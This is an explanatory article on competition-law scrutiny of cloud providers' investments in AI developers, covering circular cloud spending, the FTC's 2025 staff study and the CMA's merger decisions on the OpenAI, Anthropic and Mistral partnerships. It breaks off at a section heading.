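# Antitrust scrutiny of AI investments that return as cloud and chip revenue

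## How does an investment in an AI company come back as cloud revenue?

Between 2019 and 2024, the three largest cloud providers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, invested billions of dollars in companies that build large AI models, and those companies agreed to spend billions on their investors' computing services. Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet, and AI developers such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) rent them to train and run their models. Money therefore leaves the cloud provider as an investment and comes back as sales. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce American competition law, call this "circular spending". Chip makers have since made similar deals.

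Competition authorities took an interest because the investor also supplies computing power, which the developer and its rivals cannot do without. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year later, its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The UK's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), reviewed the same three partnerships and did not open an in-depth investigation of any of them.

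### Why compute is scarce

Compute is the industry's word for the chips, servers and data centres that train and run AI models. Training builds a model by passing enormous amounts of text and other data through it, and inference is the use of the trained model to answer users. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that conventional processors cannot do either for a large model. Developers need many specialised chips, networked to work on one computation in parallel.

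Training and running AI models can cost billions of dollars. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected the figure to reach $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers, against revenue of $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), an account of the company's stock-market prospectus.

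Few companies can supply compute on that scale, because a supplier has to buy the chips, house, connect and cool them, and secure the electricity before earning any revenue. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. Amazon spent $30.5 billion in the first half of that year. Amazon and Google also design some chips themselves and, at the time of the FTC study, let outsiders use them only through their own clouds, so other suppliers could not offer them. By January 2025, the CMA had provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business) and Google all held strong positions in this kind of computing.

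Even these suppliers ran short of AI capacity. In 2023, developers reported waiting several months for AI chips. Microsoft told investors in July 2024 that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and Amazon said much the same in October.

### Why a supplier would invest in its customer

A developer has to pay for a training run before it has a model to sell, and a young company's sales cannot cover the bill. OpenAI's revenue was only about $3.5 billion in 2024, five years after Microsoft first invested. A cloud provider can offer the developer both capital and a place in the queue for chips. It can also sell the developer's models to the businesses that already rent its computers. The CMA accepted that such partnerships can give developers access to scarce inputs and bring their models to market faster.

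The provider gets a large customer whose needs it can plan around. Building a data centre full of AI chips is risky because future demand is uncertain, and a customer that promises to buy a set amount takes on part of that risk. In return the provider, as a shareholder, takes on part of the risk that the developer fails. If the developer stops paying, the provider can limit its losses by reselling the capacity or using it internally, a fallback that one provider described in documents the FTC obtained. The provider also gains a leading model to offer its cloud customers, a reason Amazon gave publicly when it announced its investment in Anthropic in September 2023.

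The investor may also profit from a rise in the value of its shares. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. Fortune (2026) reported that the stake was worth roughly $74 billion on paper, according to an April 2026 company filing. A gain of that size would justify the investment even without any cloud revenue, so that revenue need not have been the main motive.

The FTC staff noted that cloud providers were by far the largest source of money and chips for OpenAI and Anthropic. The staff also found it unclear whether a developer could get both without accepting the other terms of the deal.

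### Three ways to write the deal

In the simplest version, the provider pays for shares in the developer with cloud credits, which let the developer use the provider's computers up to a stated value. The developer cannot pay salaries with the credits or use them on another cloud, and unused credits cost the provider little.

More often the provider pays cash and the developer signs a spending commitment, a promise to buy a set amount of cloud services over a set period. Unlike with credits, the developer can spend the cash on anything, and it can meet the commitment later from sales or other investors' money. But it must buy the services even if its plans change.

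In a third arrangement, the provider invests cash and sells compute under separate contracts, and neither formally depends on the other. The supply contract may still require a minimum spend. The paperwork may not show whether the developer could have received the investment while buying its compute elsewhere, which is the question that matters. At least one of the cloud providers said publicly that its investments and cloud commitments were separate and that different teams negotiated them, but FTC staff thought the companies' internal documents suggested a link.

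### The three original partnerships

The FTC staff compiled publicly reported figures for all three partnerships. The last column adds the position on exclusivity.

| Partnership | Reported investment | Reported spending commitment | Compute supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" | Exclusive to Microsoft until January 2025, with exceptions after that |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, leaving out any commitment tied to the second $4 billion invested | Non-exclusive; AWS is the primary provider |
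| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion | Non-exclusive |

In Google's row, Anthropic's reported commitment was larger than Google's reported investment. Anthropic would have had to find some of the money elsewhere, so the deal does not fit a simple loop in which the investor's own money comes back as revenue.

Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was the oldest and the tightest. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, a sum in March 2021 that the CMA redacted (the published total of $13 billion implies about $2 billion), $10 billion in January 2023 and, by press accounts, another $750 million in October 2024. OpenAI had to buy dedicated supercomputers that Microsoft agreed to build, and to use Microsoft's cloud, Azure, for everything else. Microsoft also got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, with exceptions, notably for artificial general intelligence.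 OpenAI kept the right to use and sell its own technology, and the two companies shared revenue from it. Microsoft's profits from the investment were capped, reportedly at $92 billion at the time of the FTC study, and anything above the limit on investors' returns would go to the non-profit that controlled OpenAI.

In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened the exclusivity. Microsoft now had a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer it the business before going to anyone else. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with others, mainly for research and training. Microsoft kept exclusivity over OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to access its models, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to Azure.

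Amazon paid its first $4 billion to Anthropic in two parts, $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, as an investment convertible into shares (UKTN, 2024). Anthropic committed to spending $4 billion on AWS over five years. AWS became its primary but not exclusive cloud provider for certain workloads, and the two companies agreed to work together on Amazon's AI chips, according to Tech Monitor. Anthropic planned to run most of its workloads on AWS and offer its future models through Bedrock, Amazon's marketplace for AI models, according to the announcement reproduced by Gilbane. Amazon invested another $4 billion in November 2024, when AWS also became Anthropic's primary training partner.

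Google had invested earlier, paying $300 million at the end of 2022 for an estimated 10% of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2023). The FTC staff's total combines $550 million that Google had reportedly invested earlier in 2023 with an agreement that October for up to $2 billion more, so it includes money that Google had not yet paid. According to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), Google's investment consisted of non-voting shares and loans convertible into more of them, and Google had a right to be consulted on significant business issues. A compute agreement covered Google's and Nvidia's chips and included a spending commitment, whose size the CMA redacted. Another agreement let Google sell Anthropic's models on its cloud. Google told ABC News that Anthropic was "free to use multiple cloud providers and does" (*Google's partnership with AI startup Anthropic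 faces scrutiny from UK competition watchdog*). The CMA agreed that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supply to avoid depending on one company.

### What the investment costs: an illustration

An investor that gets its money back as revenue has still paid for its shares, because it costs money to earn that revenue. Suppose that a cloud provider invests $4 billion in a developer, which must spend $4 billion on the provider's cloud over five years. Serving the developer costs the provider 60% of the revenue, or $2.4 billion. The net price of the shares depends on what the provider would otherwise have done with the computers.

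| $ billion | Capacity would have stood idle | Others would have paid the same price |
|---|---|---|
| Cash invested | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Revenue from the developer | +4.0 | +4.0 |
| Cost of serving the developer | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Profit given up on other customers | 0 | −1.6 |
| Economic cost of the stake | −2.4 | −4.0 |

If the provider has idle capacity, a $4 billion claim on the developer costs it a net $2.4 billion. If other customers are waiting for that capacity, the claim costs the full $4 billion, because the provider would have earned the $1.6 billion margin anyway. The same is true if the developer would have bought the same services from this provider with someone else's money. If the provider could have sold only a share *p* of the capacity elsewhere at the same price, the net cost in billions of dollars is 4 − 1.6 × (1 − *p*), or $3.2 billion when *p* is one half.

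The example understates the investor's net outlay because it doesn't discount the money collected over the five years after the upfront payment. At a discount rate of 10%, the net outlay in the idle case rises to about $2.8 billion.

Because computers were scarce in 2023 and 2024, the real deals were closer to the right-hand column, at least for capacity that already existed. A discount raises the cost. If other customers would have paid $5 billion for computers that the developer got for $4 billion, the stake has cost the provider $5 billion. The FTC staff found that some partners' discounts were significantly larger than certain advertised ones, but could not compare them with the discounts that other big customers negotiated in private. Over several years, however, a provider can build more, and the capacity it adds for its partner need not take computers away from other customers. The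 investment may therefore cost the provider more in a shortage than in a glut. In a glut, a cloud provider can also outbid an ordinary investor, who earns no margin on the developer's computing bill.

### Artificial revenue is a different complaint

Revenue is $4 billion in both columns, so it can't be used to tell which case applies. The revenue is real in both, since the chips run and the developer gets a trained model out of them. It is less clear how much the sale shows about demand. The sale is as good evidence of demand as any other if the developer would have bought the same compute with another investor's money. But if the developer bought only because the supplier was paying, the supplier is partly reporting its own spending as sales.

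*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) takes the harsher view, arguing that each investment set a floor for the developer's next valuation and that high training costs served to justify the price. Grogan also argues that an investor who sells computing to a start-up does not press it to cut its computing bill, as an ordinary investor would. That reasoning about incentives is sound, but the broader claim that circular financing was collapsing by March 2026 now looks wrong. Kahn reports that Anthropic's first-half revenue had risen 1,300% in a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in that half, and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. By then customers were covering its computing costs. These figures do not show how much of the cloud revenue of 2023 and 2024 depended on investors'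 money, and four-fifths of the 2026 computing bill went on research, which a developer could cut if it could no longer raise capital.

Financial fragility is another separate worry. Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud services, while many of its own customers can leave at little or no notice. If they did, its shareholders and suppliers could lose a great deal. But competition law does not exist to protect investors from bad bets or to check how companies describe their sales. A deal could shut a cloud provider's rivals out even if the revenue it produced were entirely genuine, and it could inflate that provider's revenue while rivals still had all the chips and customers they needed.

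### How such a deal could harm competition

Input foreclosure means shutting rivals out by denying them something they need. A cloud provider with a stake in one developer might limit how much compute competing developers can get or charge them more for it. The input can also be a model. The CMA worried that Microsoft might restrict rival cloud providers' and software makers' access to OpenAI's models.

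Customer foreclosure occurs when a company's rivals lose access to buyers. If the largest developers must spend their budgets with their investors, other cloud companies lose access to the buyers who would make expansion worthwhile.

Switching costs are the money, time and engineering work needed to move to another supplier. A minimum spending commitment raises them because a developer that leaves early may have to pay both the old supplier and the new one. Writing software for chips that only one cloud offers also raises them.

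An investor that also supplies an AI company may learn confidential information about its methods, finances and customer demand. All three cloud providers build their own AI models, so they could use that information to compete against the company.

The investor and the developer may also compete less hard with each other. Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, for example, but because Google owns part of Anthropic, it recovers some of what it loses when customers switch to Claude. With a 10% stake the effect is small, about ten cents for each dollar of profit that shifts to the developer, but it grows with the size of the stake.

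## What did the FTC's study find, and what did it leave unproved?

The likelihood of each of these harms depended partly on contracts that the companies had not published. US merger review had not revealed the contracts either, because none of the companies had notified the antitrust agencies of the deals in advance. *Cloud service-AI partnerships*, by the antitrust lawyers Weber and Levesque (2025), explains why. Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI as defined by the notification law, and OpenAI, as a non-profit, was exempt regardless of the amount invested. Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic through notes that would later convert into shares, and the law required no filing until the notes converted.

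### Evidence from five companies

The FTC instead used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to supply information for a study without accusing them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC voted 3–0 to send orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and gave them 45 days to respond. It asked for the contracts, the strategic reasons for each deal, and senior managers' analyses of how the deal would affect competition. It also asked for documents from January 2022 onwards about exclusivity and each company's willingness to supply others.

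The companies sent material until September 2024. On 17 January 2025, three days before Donald Trump took office, the FTC voted 5–0 to let its staff publish their findings. The staff had combined or anonymised the confidential information and blacked out many passages.

All of that confidential evidence came from the companies that had made the deals. The FTC staff gathered none from rival cloud providers, other AI developers or business customers, and wrote that a judgement about competition would need it. They also did not define a market, which means working out which products compete with each other, so they could not measure any company's market power. They did not assess whether any company had broken the law.

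### What the contracts gave the cloud providers

The study covered only three partnerships, so "multiple" in the staff's text must mean two or three, while "at least one" could mean one, two or three. The table groups the main terms by which of these phrases the staff used.

| Term | How widely staff found it |
|---|---|
| Shares in the developer, or rights to its profits | All three partnerships |
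| Commitment to spend billions on the investor's cloud | All three, according to press reports |
| Discounted compute | A general feature, without a count |
| Share of the developer's revenue | Multiple, according to company documents; all three, according to press reports |
| Limits on sharing the partnership's benefits with other clouds | Multiple |
| Provider's access to models, training methods or source code | Multiple, sometimes with a right to test or sell the technology |
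| Right of the provider's executives to consult with or advise the developer | At least one |
| Advance notice of important decisions | At least one |
| Parity between the provider's cloud and the developer's own service | At least one |
| Exchange of employees | At least one |
| Financial and performance data that the contract obliges the developer to hand over | At least one |
| Provider's access to the outputs of the developer's models | At least one |

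The parity clause is the least familiar of these. An AI developer can sell access to its models directly or through a cloud provider's marketplace, and the two channels compete for the same business customers. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on the provider's cloud, or attract customers to its own service by offering substantially better models there. One provider wrote that it had sought parity in timing, features, prices, marketing and sales commissions. Such a clause protects a provider that has spent money promoting its partner's models, but it also limits how the developer can compete with its investor.

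Providers could also gain influence through developers' boards. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024, and Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. The FTC staff wrote that consultation rights might let providers influence developers, but that companies had used these rights to varying degrees. Some providers' documents described buying the developer outright as a possibility, while other documents were less favorable to the idea.

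Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, boasted of the company's extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, saying in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared overnight, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Most of the other evidence doesn't name a company, which makes it hard to tell which terms belong to the same deal. The terms reported for "at least one" partnership could all come from a single, very tight deal, or they could be spread across three looser ones. The staff's headings also tend to be broader than the text beneath them, and the staff warn in a footnote that some terms may not apply to every partnership.

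### What the companies wrote internally

The internal documents are better evidence than the contracts of why the providers wanted these deals. One provider's list of strategic reasons for its partnership began with the chance of a large cloud commitment. As the previous section noted, a provider had said publicly that separate teams made the investment decision and negotiated the cloud contract. The staff did not say whether this was the same company. Even if it was, the list and the public statement could both be accurate, since separate teams may pursue a common plan. The list is good evidence that the provider wanted the revenue. To prove that it made the investment conditional on that revenue, an investigator would need draft contracts, or testimony about what happened when a developer asked for investment without a cloud deal.

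One provider planned to resell or reuse its computers if its partner stopped paying. It thought default "improbable" and expected to recover its capital spending either way. This is ordinary prudence, and it makes the investment look less reckless. But it also means the provider thought other customers, who were then waiting for chips, could use the computers.

One provider wrote in 2023 that it was "unable to serve a growing number of startups" that needed short bursts of chip capacity to train or adjust their models but could not commit to long contracts. A provider also complained in a document that "a few large customers", on steep discounts, were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips and that this was "driving hoarding behavior". Neither quotation, as published, names an AI partner as the cause. The large customers may have included the partner, or they may all have been companies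 in which the provider had no stake.

Other documents dealt with what providers hoped to learn. One provider called its partnership a "bridge" until its own models could compete. At another company, or perhaps the same one, executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for both the partner's models and their own. Both attitudes would interest a competition authority. The first suggests that the provider is gathering knowledge to compete later, while the second suggests that an investment may remove a competitor, because the provider stops building models it would otherwise have built.

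### Compute and talent

Section 5 of the staff report lists three "areas to watch". One of them, access to compute and engineers, covers input and customer foreclosure and the risk that a provider favours its own AI models over its partner's.

The documents establish that chips were scarce and that some startups went without, but not that the partnerships caused this. Demand for AI chips jumped everywhere in 2023, and startups would have waited even if no cloud provider had owned a share in any AI company.

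The shortage affects the provider's incentives. Suppose a provider earns a 40% margin on compute and owns 10% of a developer. If it turns away $100 million of business from the developer's rival, it loses $40 million. To recover that through its stake, it needs the developer to earn another $400 million in profit, which is a lot to expect. In a shortage, however, another customer takes the capacity immediately, so the refusal costs almost nothing. A provider whose own models also compete with the rival has more to gain from refusing. The staff were therefore right to treat scarcity as relevant, although it is not evidence that anyone refused a sale.

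To show harm, an investigator would compare prices and waiting times for partners and for similar customers without partnerships, before and after each investment. The investigator would also have to ask the startups whether they found chips elsewhere. The FTC's study fell far short of this. Its staff compared the partners' discounts only with advertised ones, which vary widely. Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI chips to customers who committed for three years, while one industry guide listed 6% as reasonable for a customer promising AWS $1 million a year. A customer promising billions would expect a larger discount. A more useful comparison would be with other very large customers, whose private terms the staff had not requested.

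The evidence on talent is thinner. One company described the "talent bar" as exceptionally high, and another wrote that only a few groups in the world knew how to train a large language model. The staff noted that the heads of three AI startups, Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, had moved to Microsoft, Google and Amazon in 2024. Those moves came from separate deals, in which a large company hired a startup's leaders and in some cases licensed its technology. Within the partnerships, the staff found that employees of at least one company spent most of their time working with its partner. This reduces the number of engineers available to rivals only if it stops them from changing jobs. The staff left open whether the partnerships would concentrate talent in a few companies.

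### Switching costs

The spending commitments and exclusivity clauses are real obstacles to changing cloud provider, and the technical obstacles are plausible. Software written for Amazon's AI chips does not run on Nvidia's, or vice versa, so a developer that moves may have to rewrite the code that controls the chips. Cloud providers may also charge customers "egress fees" for taking their data elsewhere.

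The study has little information on how large these costs were. Its only evidence of how long a move takes is that OpenAI, which agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, still seemed to be moving 17 months later. FTC staff inferred this from a programmer's note, "move to azure", on a change to code OpenAI had published for an old model. The note does not show when OpenAI moved its main work or how much the move cost.

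A commitment binds a developer only if it exceeds what the developer would have bought from that supplier anyway. Anthropic's promise to spend $4 billion with AWS over five years averages $800 million a year, which may have been a large part of its budget in 2023. According to figures Kahn took from its prospectus, by the first half of 2026 Anthropic was spending about $12 billion on research computing and serving customers. The original promise would have left most of that budget free, but Anthropic has since made far larger commitments. An investigator would want to know what share of the developer's needs each commitment covered when it was signed, what moving a model to another cloud would cost, and whether a rival cloud had a better offer rejected.

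FTC staff documented circular spending but did not measure its effect on competition. In a blog post published with their findings, they listed the effects of committed spending, cloud credits and egress fees among the questions for future study.

### Sensitive information

The documents are strongest on confidential information, because they describe both what the providers received and what some of them meant to do with it. One provider saw weekly revenue trends and news about its partner's customers. That provider or another called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them, which it thought could speed up their development. A company in the study wrote of the risk that providers would end up "cloning" their partners' research, and a provider noted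 that its partner still saw it as a competitive threat.

A provider could also learn how a rival cloud provider's marketplace is doing if a developer it has invested in discloses its earnings there. And because all three providers run their own marketplaces, they can see how customers use models from developers they have no partnership with.

Sharing information has benefits and is sometimes a purpose of the deal. One participant estimated that working together on chip design had improved the performance a provider got for its money. A developer may also let its partner train on its outputs in return for cheaper compute, in effect selling the information. Sharing would cause harm if the provider used confidential data to copy products or time its own launches, or if developers invested less because they expected this. The FTC staff did not report an example of either. They suggested measuring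 the advantage by checking what information providers without a partnership could get. It would also help to know whether providers separated the people who saw a partner's data from those building competing models, a question the staff raised in a blog post but did not answer.

### The chair and the dissenters

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, described the results more boldly than her staff had. She said in the press release that big technology companies' partnerships "can create lock-in", cut startups off from inputs they need for AI, and expose confidential information in ways that damage fair competition. The staff had written "could", "might" and "may". Khan's "can" is still a claim about what is possible, and the documents support it well on information and moderately on lock-in. They support it on depriving startups of inputs only if the partnerships, and not the general shortage,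 kept startups from getting chips.

Bloomberg's *Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership Raises Antitrust Concerns, FTC Says* (2025) reported that the FTC had said Microsoft's investment raised concerns that the company could extend its dominance in cloud computing into AI. But the FTC staff had made no finding that Microsoft was dominant, and Weber and Levesque point out that the word "monopoly" does not appear in the staff's text.

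Two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from section 5. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that Congress, state officials and the public deserved to know how the partnerships worked. He thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, so the FTC should avoid stifling it with regulation but also prevent incumbents from taking control of AI developers to weaken that challenge. He objected to section 5 because he thought a study of three partnerships, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the partnerships themselves. Since the staff had admitted this, he argued, the Commission should not have published their speculation. He advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism".

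Ferguson was right that section 5 proves no harm, but it is still worth reading because some of the most revealing documents, including those about startups, hoarding and cloning, appear only there. The study's speed and narrow scope are reasons to distrust predictions drawn from those documents, but not to doubt that the documents are authentic.

Holyoak (2025) shared these concerns in a separate statement, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She valued the study's detail about a handful of important deals, which in her view left "no doubt about the significant roles" of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in shaping AI. She also suggested that future work examine whether contracts between cloud providers and developers might contain terms or design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products. Much like the staff's areas to watch, this is an open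 question, and the study contains no evidence on it either way.

Lawyers disagreed about what the two statements meant for enforcement. In *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs took them as a sign that the new Republican majority would look hard at the big companies' role in AI, but thought the staff's caveats made the report less useful as a basis for a case. By August, Weber and Levesque thought action against the partnerships was unlikely if it might impede innovation.

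### Did the study find nothing?

Microsoft had defended its partnership with OpenAI from the start as a way of creating competition. Nadella told the World Economic Forum in January 2024 that partnerships were one way to compete with "players who are vertically integrated", meaning companies such as Google that own every stage from chips to products, as Fortune (2024) reported. When the FTC staff published the study a year later, Microsoft's deputy general counsel, Rima Alaily, told Bloomberg that the deal had enabled one of the world's most successful AI startups. Google, Amazon and Anthropic declined to comment. Microsoft's defence is plausible, since OpenAI might have been a much weaker rival to Google without Microsoft's computers. The study cannot settle the question because the staff did not examine what would have happened without the deals, or with an investment that left OpenAI free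 to buy compute anywhere.

Steidler was harsher in *FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, an article for the Lexington Institute, a think tank. He argued that the FTC had found nothing, and compared Khan to a prosecutor who wins headlines with an indictment and then buries the acquittal. He is correct if "nothing" means no violation, but the staff did not clear the companies either. They found parity clauses, compulsory reporting of financial data and a plan to train on a partner's outputs, and said they had not assessed the effects.

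Steidler's evidence of healthy competition does not show whether a developer without a cloud provider's backing could have bought enough compute to compete. He cites $178 billion of venture funding for American companies in 2024, but that total is not limited to AI. He also cites Google's drive to get 500 million people using Gemini and overtake ChatGPT. That competition is real and benefits consumers, but it is between one of the three cloud providers and a developer that another of them financed.

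## When does supplying compute give an investor control?

FTC staff described ways a cloud provider might influence an AI developer. The CMA had to decide how much influence each provider actually had, because it can review a partnership as a merger only if the investor has gained some degree of control. Between May 2024 and March 2025, it decided that four such partnerships fell outside its merger powers, so it did not decide whether they harmed competition.

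### What counts as a merger in Britain

A deal must pass tests of control, size and timing to become what UK law calls a "relevant merger situation".

The law recognises three levels of control. An investor with material influence can affect a company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing some of its plans. An investor with de facto control can determine that policy without a controlling shareholding. A controlling interest gives the investor outright legal control. Reaching any of these levels can count as a merger, and so can moving up from one to the next. Material influence is a low threshold by international standards. According to the law firm Willkie, it generally covers any stake of 25% or more, and can cover a smaller one if the investor also has, for example, a board seat.

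When the CMA examined the Anthropic deals, a deal met the size requirement if the developer's annual UK turnover was above £70 million, or if the two companies together supplied or bought at least 25% of some product or service in the UK and the deal increased that share. In January 2025 the turnover threshold rose to £100 million and a third, "hybrid" test took effect. It applies to acquirers with UK turnover above £350 million, as Latham & Watkins explain in *UK Government Consults on Significant Legislative Changes to Merger Control Regime* (2026). An acquirer that already supplies a third of some UK market can meet this test even if it doesn't compete with the developer, provided the developer has some connection to the UK.

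The CMA has four months to send a completed deal to an in-depth investigation. That period starts when the deal completes or when its main facts become public or reach the CMA, whichever is later.

The four partnerships failed at different points:

| Partnership | Decision | Control | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Not decided |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Failed both tests |
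| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Failed on turnover; share not decided |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not de facto control | Not decided |

### How a supply contract can confer influence

Mistral, a French AI developer, had agreed to buy computing from Microsoft and offer its main commercial models on Azure. Microsoft put €15 million into bonds that would convert into less than 1% of Mistral's shares, too small a stake to give it any real say as a shareholder. But the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a compute contract can itself confer material influence if it makes a developer so dependent that the supplier can sway its commercial policy. Exclusivity would suggest such influence, as would terms restricting how the developer sells its technology. The same reasoning applies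 to a contract to distribute a developer's models.

Mistral did not depend on Microsoft in this sense. Microsoft's contract covered a fairly small share of the computing Mistral had arranged to buy, and customers could also get Mistral's models through Amazon's marketplace and elsewhere.

Morrison Foerster's *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control* points out that the principle can apply even if the supplier owns no shares. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* criticised the test as so vague that it cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer, and warned that this might discourage investment. The test is vague partly because dependence can change while the contract stays the same. A contract that supplies nearly all of a young company's computing may supply only a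 small part of it two years later. But the CMA did not treat dependence as enough by itself, and also asked whether the supplier could use it to change what the developer did.

### Anthropic's two investors

*Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) found that the partnership met neither size test. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million. The CMA also found no basis for a combined share of 25%, after trying various descriptions of what the two companies sold and various ways of measuring their shares, including with information from third parties. It therefore did not decide whether Amazon had material influence, which Amazon denied, but it noted that Amazon's right to consult with and advise Anthropic's managers could contribute to such a finding. Amazon invested its second $4 billion two months after the decision.

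In Google's case, the CMA did decide the question of influence, and found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no voting rights and no seat on Anthropic's board. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. Amazon and other shareholders also had technical expertise, which made Google's advice less likely to carry unusual weight. Anthropic also bought computing from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and kept raising money from a range of investors. None of the supply or funding contracts required Anthropic to get Google's consent for its decisions.

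The CMA checked internal documents for signs that Google influenced Anthropic. The documents showed a lot of contact between the companies, mostly about technical matters, but no sign that Anthropic deferred to Google when setting its own commercial policy. This is better evidence that Google lacked influence than the fact that its shares were non-voting, because a supplier can have influence without votes.

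The weak point in the CMA's reasoning is that it treated Amazon as a counterweight to Google, although it had never decided how much influence Amazon itself had. The two investors compete for Anthropic's business, but both sell cloud services and AI chips and would lose if Anthropic built its own data centres or steered customers away from cloud marketplaces. On such questions, a second cloud investor might add to the pressure on Anthropic.

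### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was harder to judge because Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, and an upheaval at OpenAI in November 2023 suggested that it might have.

On 17 November the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new research lab. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly offered jobs to any who wanted them. On 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a largely new board. The CMA began investigating on 8 December.

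The CMA concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's help, but OpenAI's executives and staff had also pressed the board. Microsoft had little direct contact with the directors, and its views on the new board reached them only through Altman. It had also received less than an hour's notice of the dismissal, which makes it unlikely that it was running OpenAI. Still, Microsoft could credibly offer to hire almost the entire company, as few investors could, because it already had the computers and a licence to the technology.

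#### What the companies told the CMA

OpenAI changed its account during the investigation. At first it told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, which the CMA redacted, and it gave examples of Microsoft using these "potential levers".

By that autumn the two companies were changing their compute terms, and OpenAI was planning a restructuring in which it thought Microsoft might seek more influence. OpenAI therefore had a reason to stress Microsoft's power. Microsoft's admission also served its own interests, because influence that began in 2019 was far outside the four-month limit. Neither company's account is strong evidence by itself, so the CMA was right to look at what their executives had written to each other before the investigation began.

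#### Money

Microsoft's formal rights in OpenAI were mostly ordinary investor protections. But the CMA found from internal documents that Microsoft had used its position as largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. The published decision omits what Microsoft asked for.

That influence had weakened by the end of the investigation. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia, and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the non-profit's board in December 2023 but gave it up in July 2024. The board grew from four members to ten, of whom only Altman was also an OpenAI executive.

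#### Compute

Supplying compute gave Microsoft its clearest means of putting pressure on OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier while OpenAI's needs were growing rapidly. According to the CMA, the exclusivity had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds. These commercial effects resemble the foreclosure that the CMA feared, but the details are redacted, and the CMA did not measure any effect on competition.

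In January 2025, Microsoft switched to a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing capacity, which let OpenAI buy whatever Microsoft did not supply from other providers, except capacity for its API. Microsoft also separately allowed OpenAI to build extra capacity with others. This let OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend $100 billion initially.

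A right of first refusal is looser than exclusivity because the customer can buy elsewhere if the supplier cannot meet its needs. It still favours the supplier, since a rival cloud provider may hesitate to spend months planning a data centre for OpenAI if Microsoft can take the order at the end. Microsoft also learns what OpenAI wants to buy. The CMA noted "important limitations" on OpenAI's new freedom and concluded that Microsoft could still use compute to exert a high degree of influence.

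#### Intellectual property

Microsoft's exclusive licence and related restrictions gave it some say over how OpenAI sold its technology. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the software company apparently built its own product using OpenAI's API. The CMA did not publish enough to show whether Microsoft blocked the collaboration.

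OpenAI also acted independently of Microsoft at times. In August 2023 it launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which targeted Microsoft's existing business customers. It also connected ChatGPT to Google Drive, a competitor of Microsoft's OneDrive. Microsoft cited OpenAI's partnership with Apple, but the CMA found that Microsoft seemed content with that deal, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI could do against Microsoft's wishes.

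#### Influence without control

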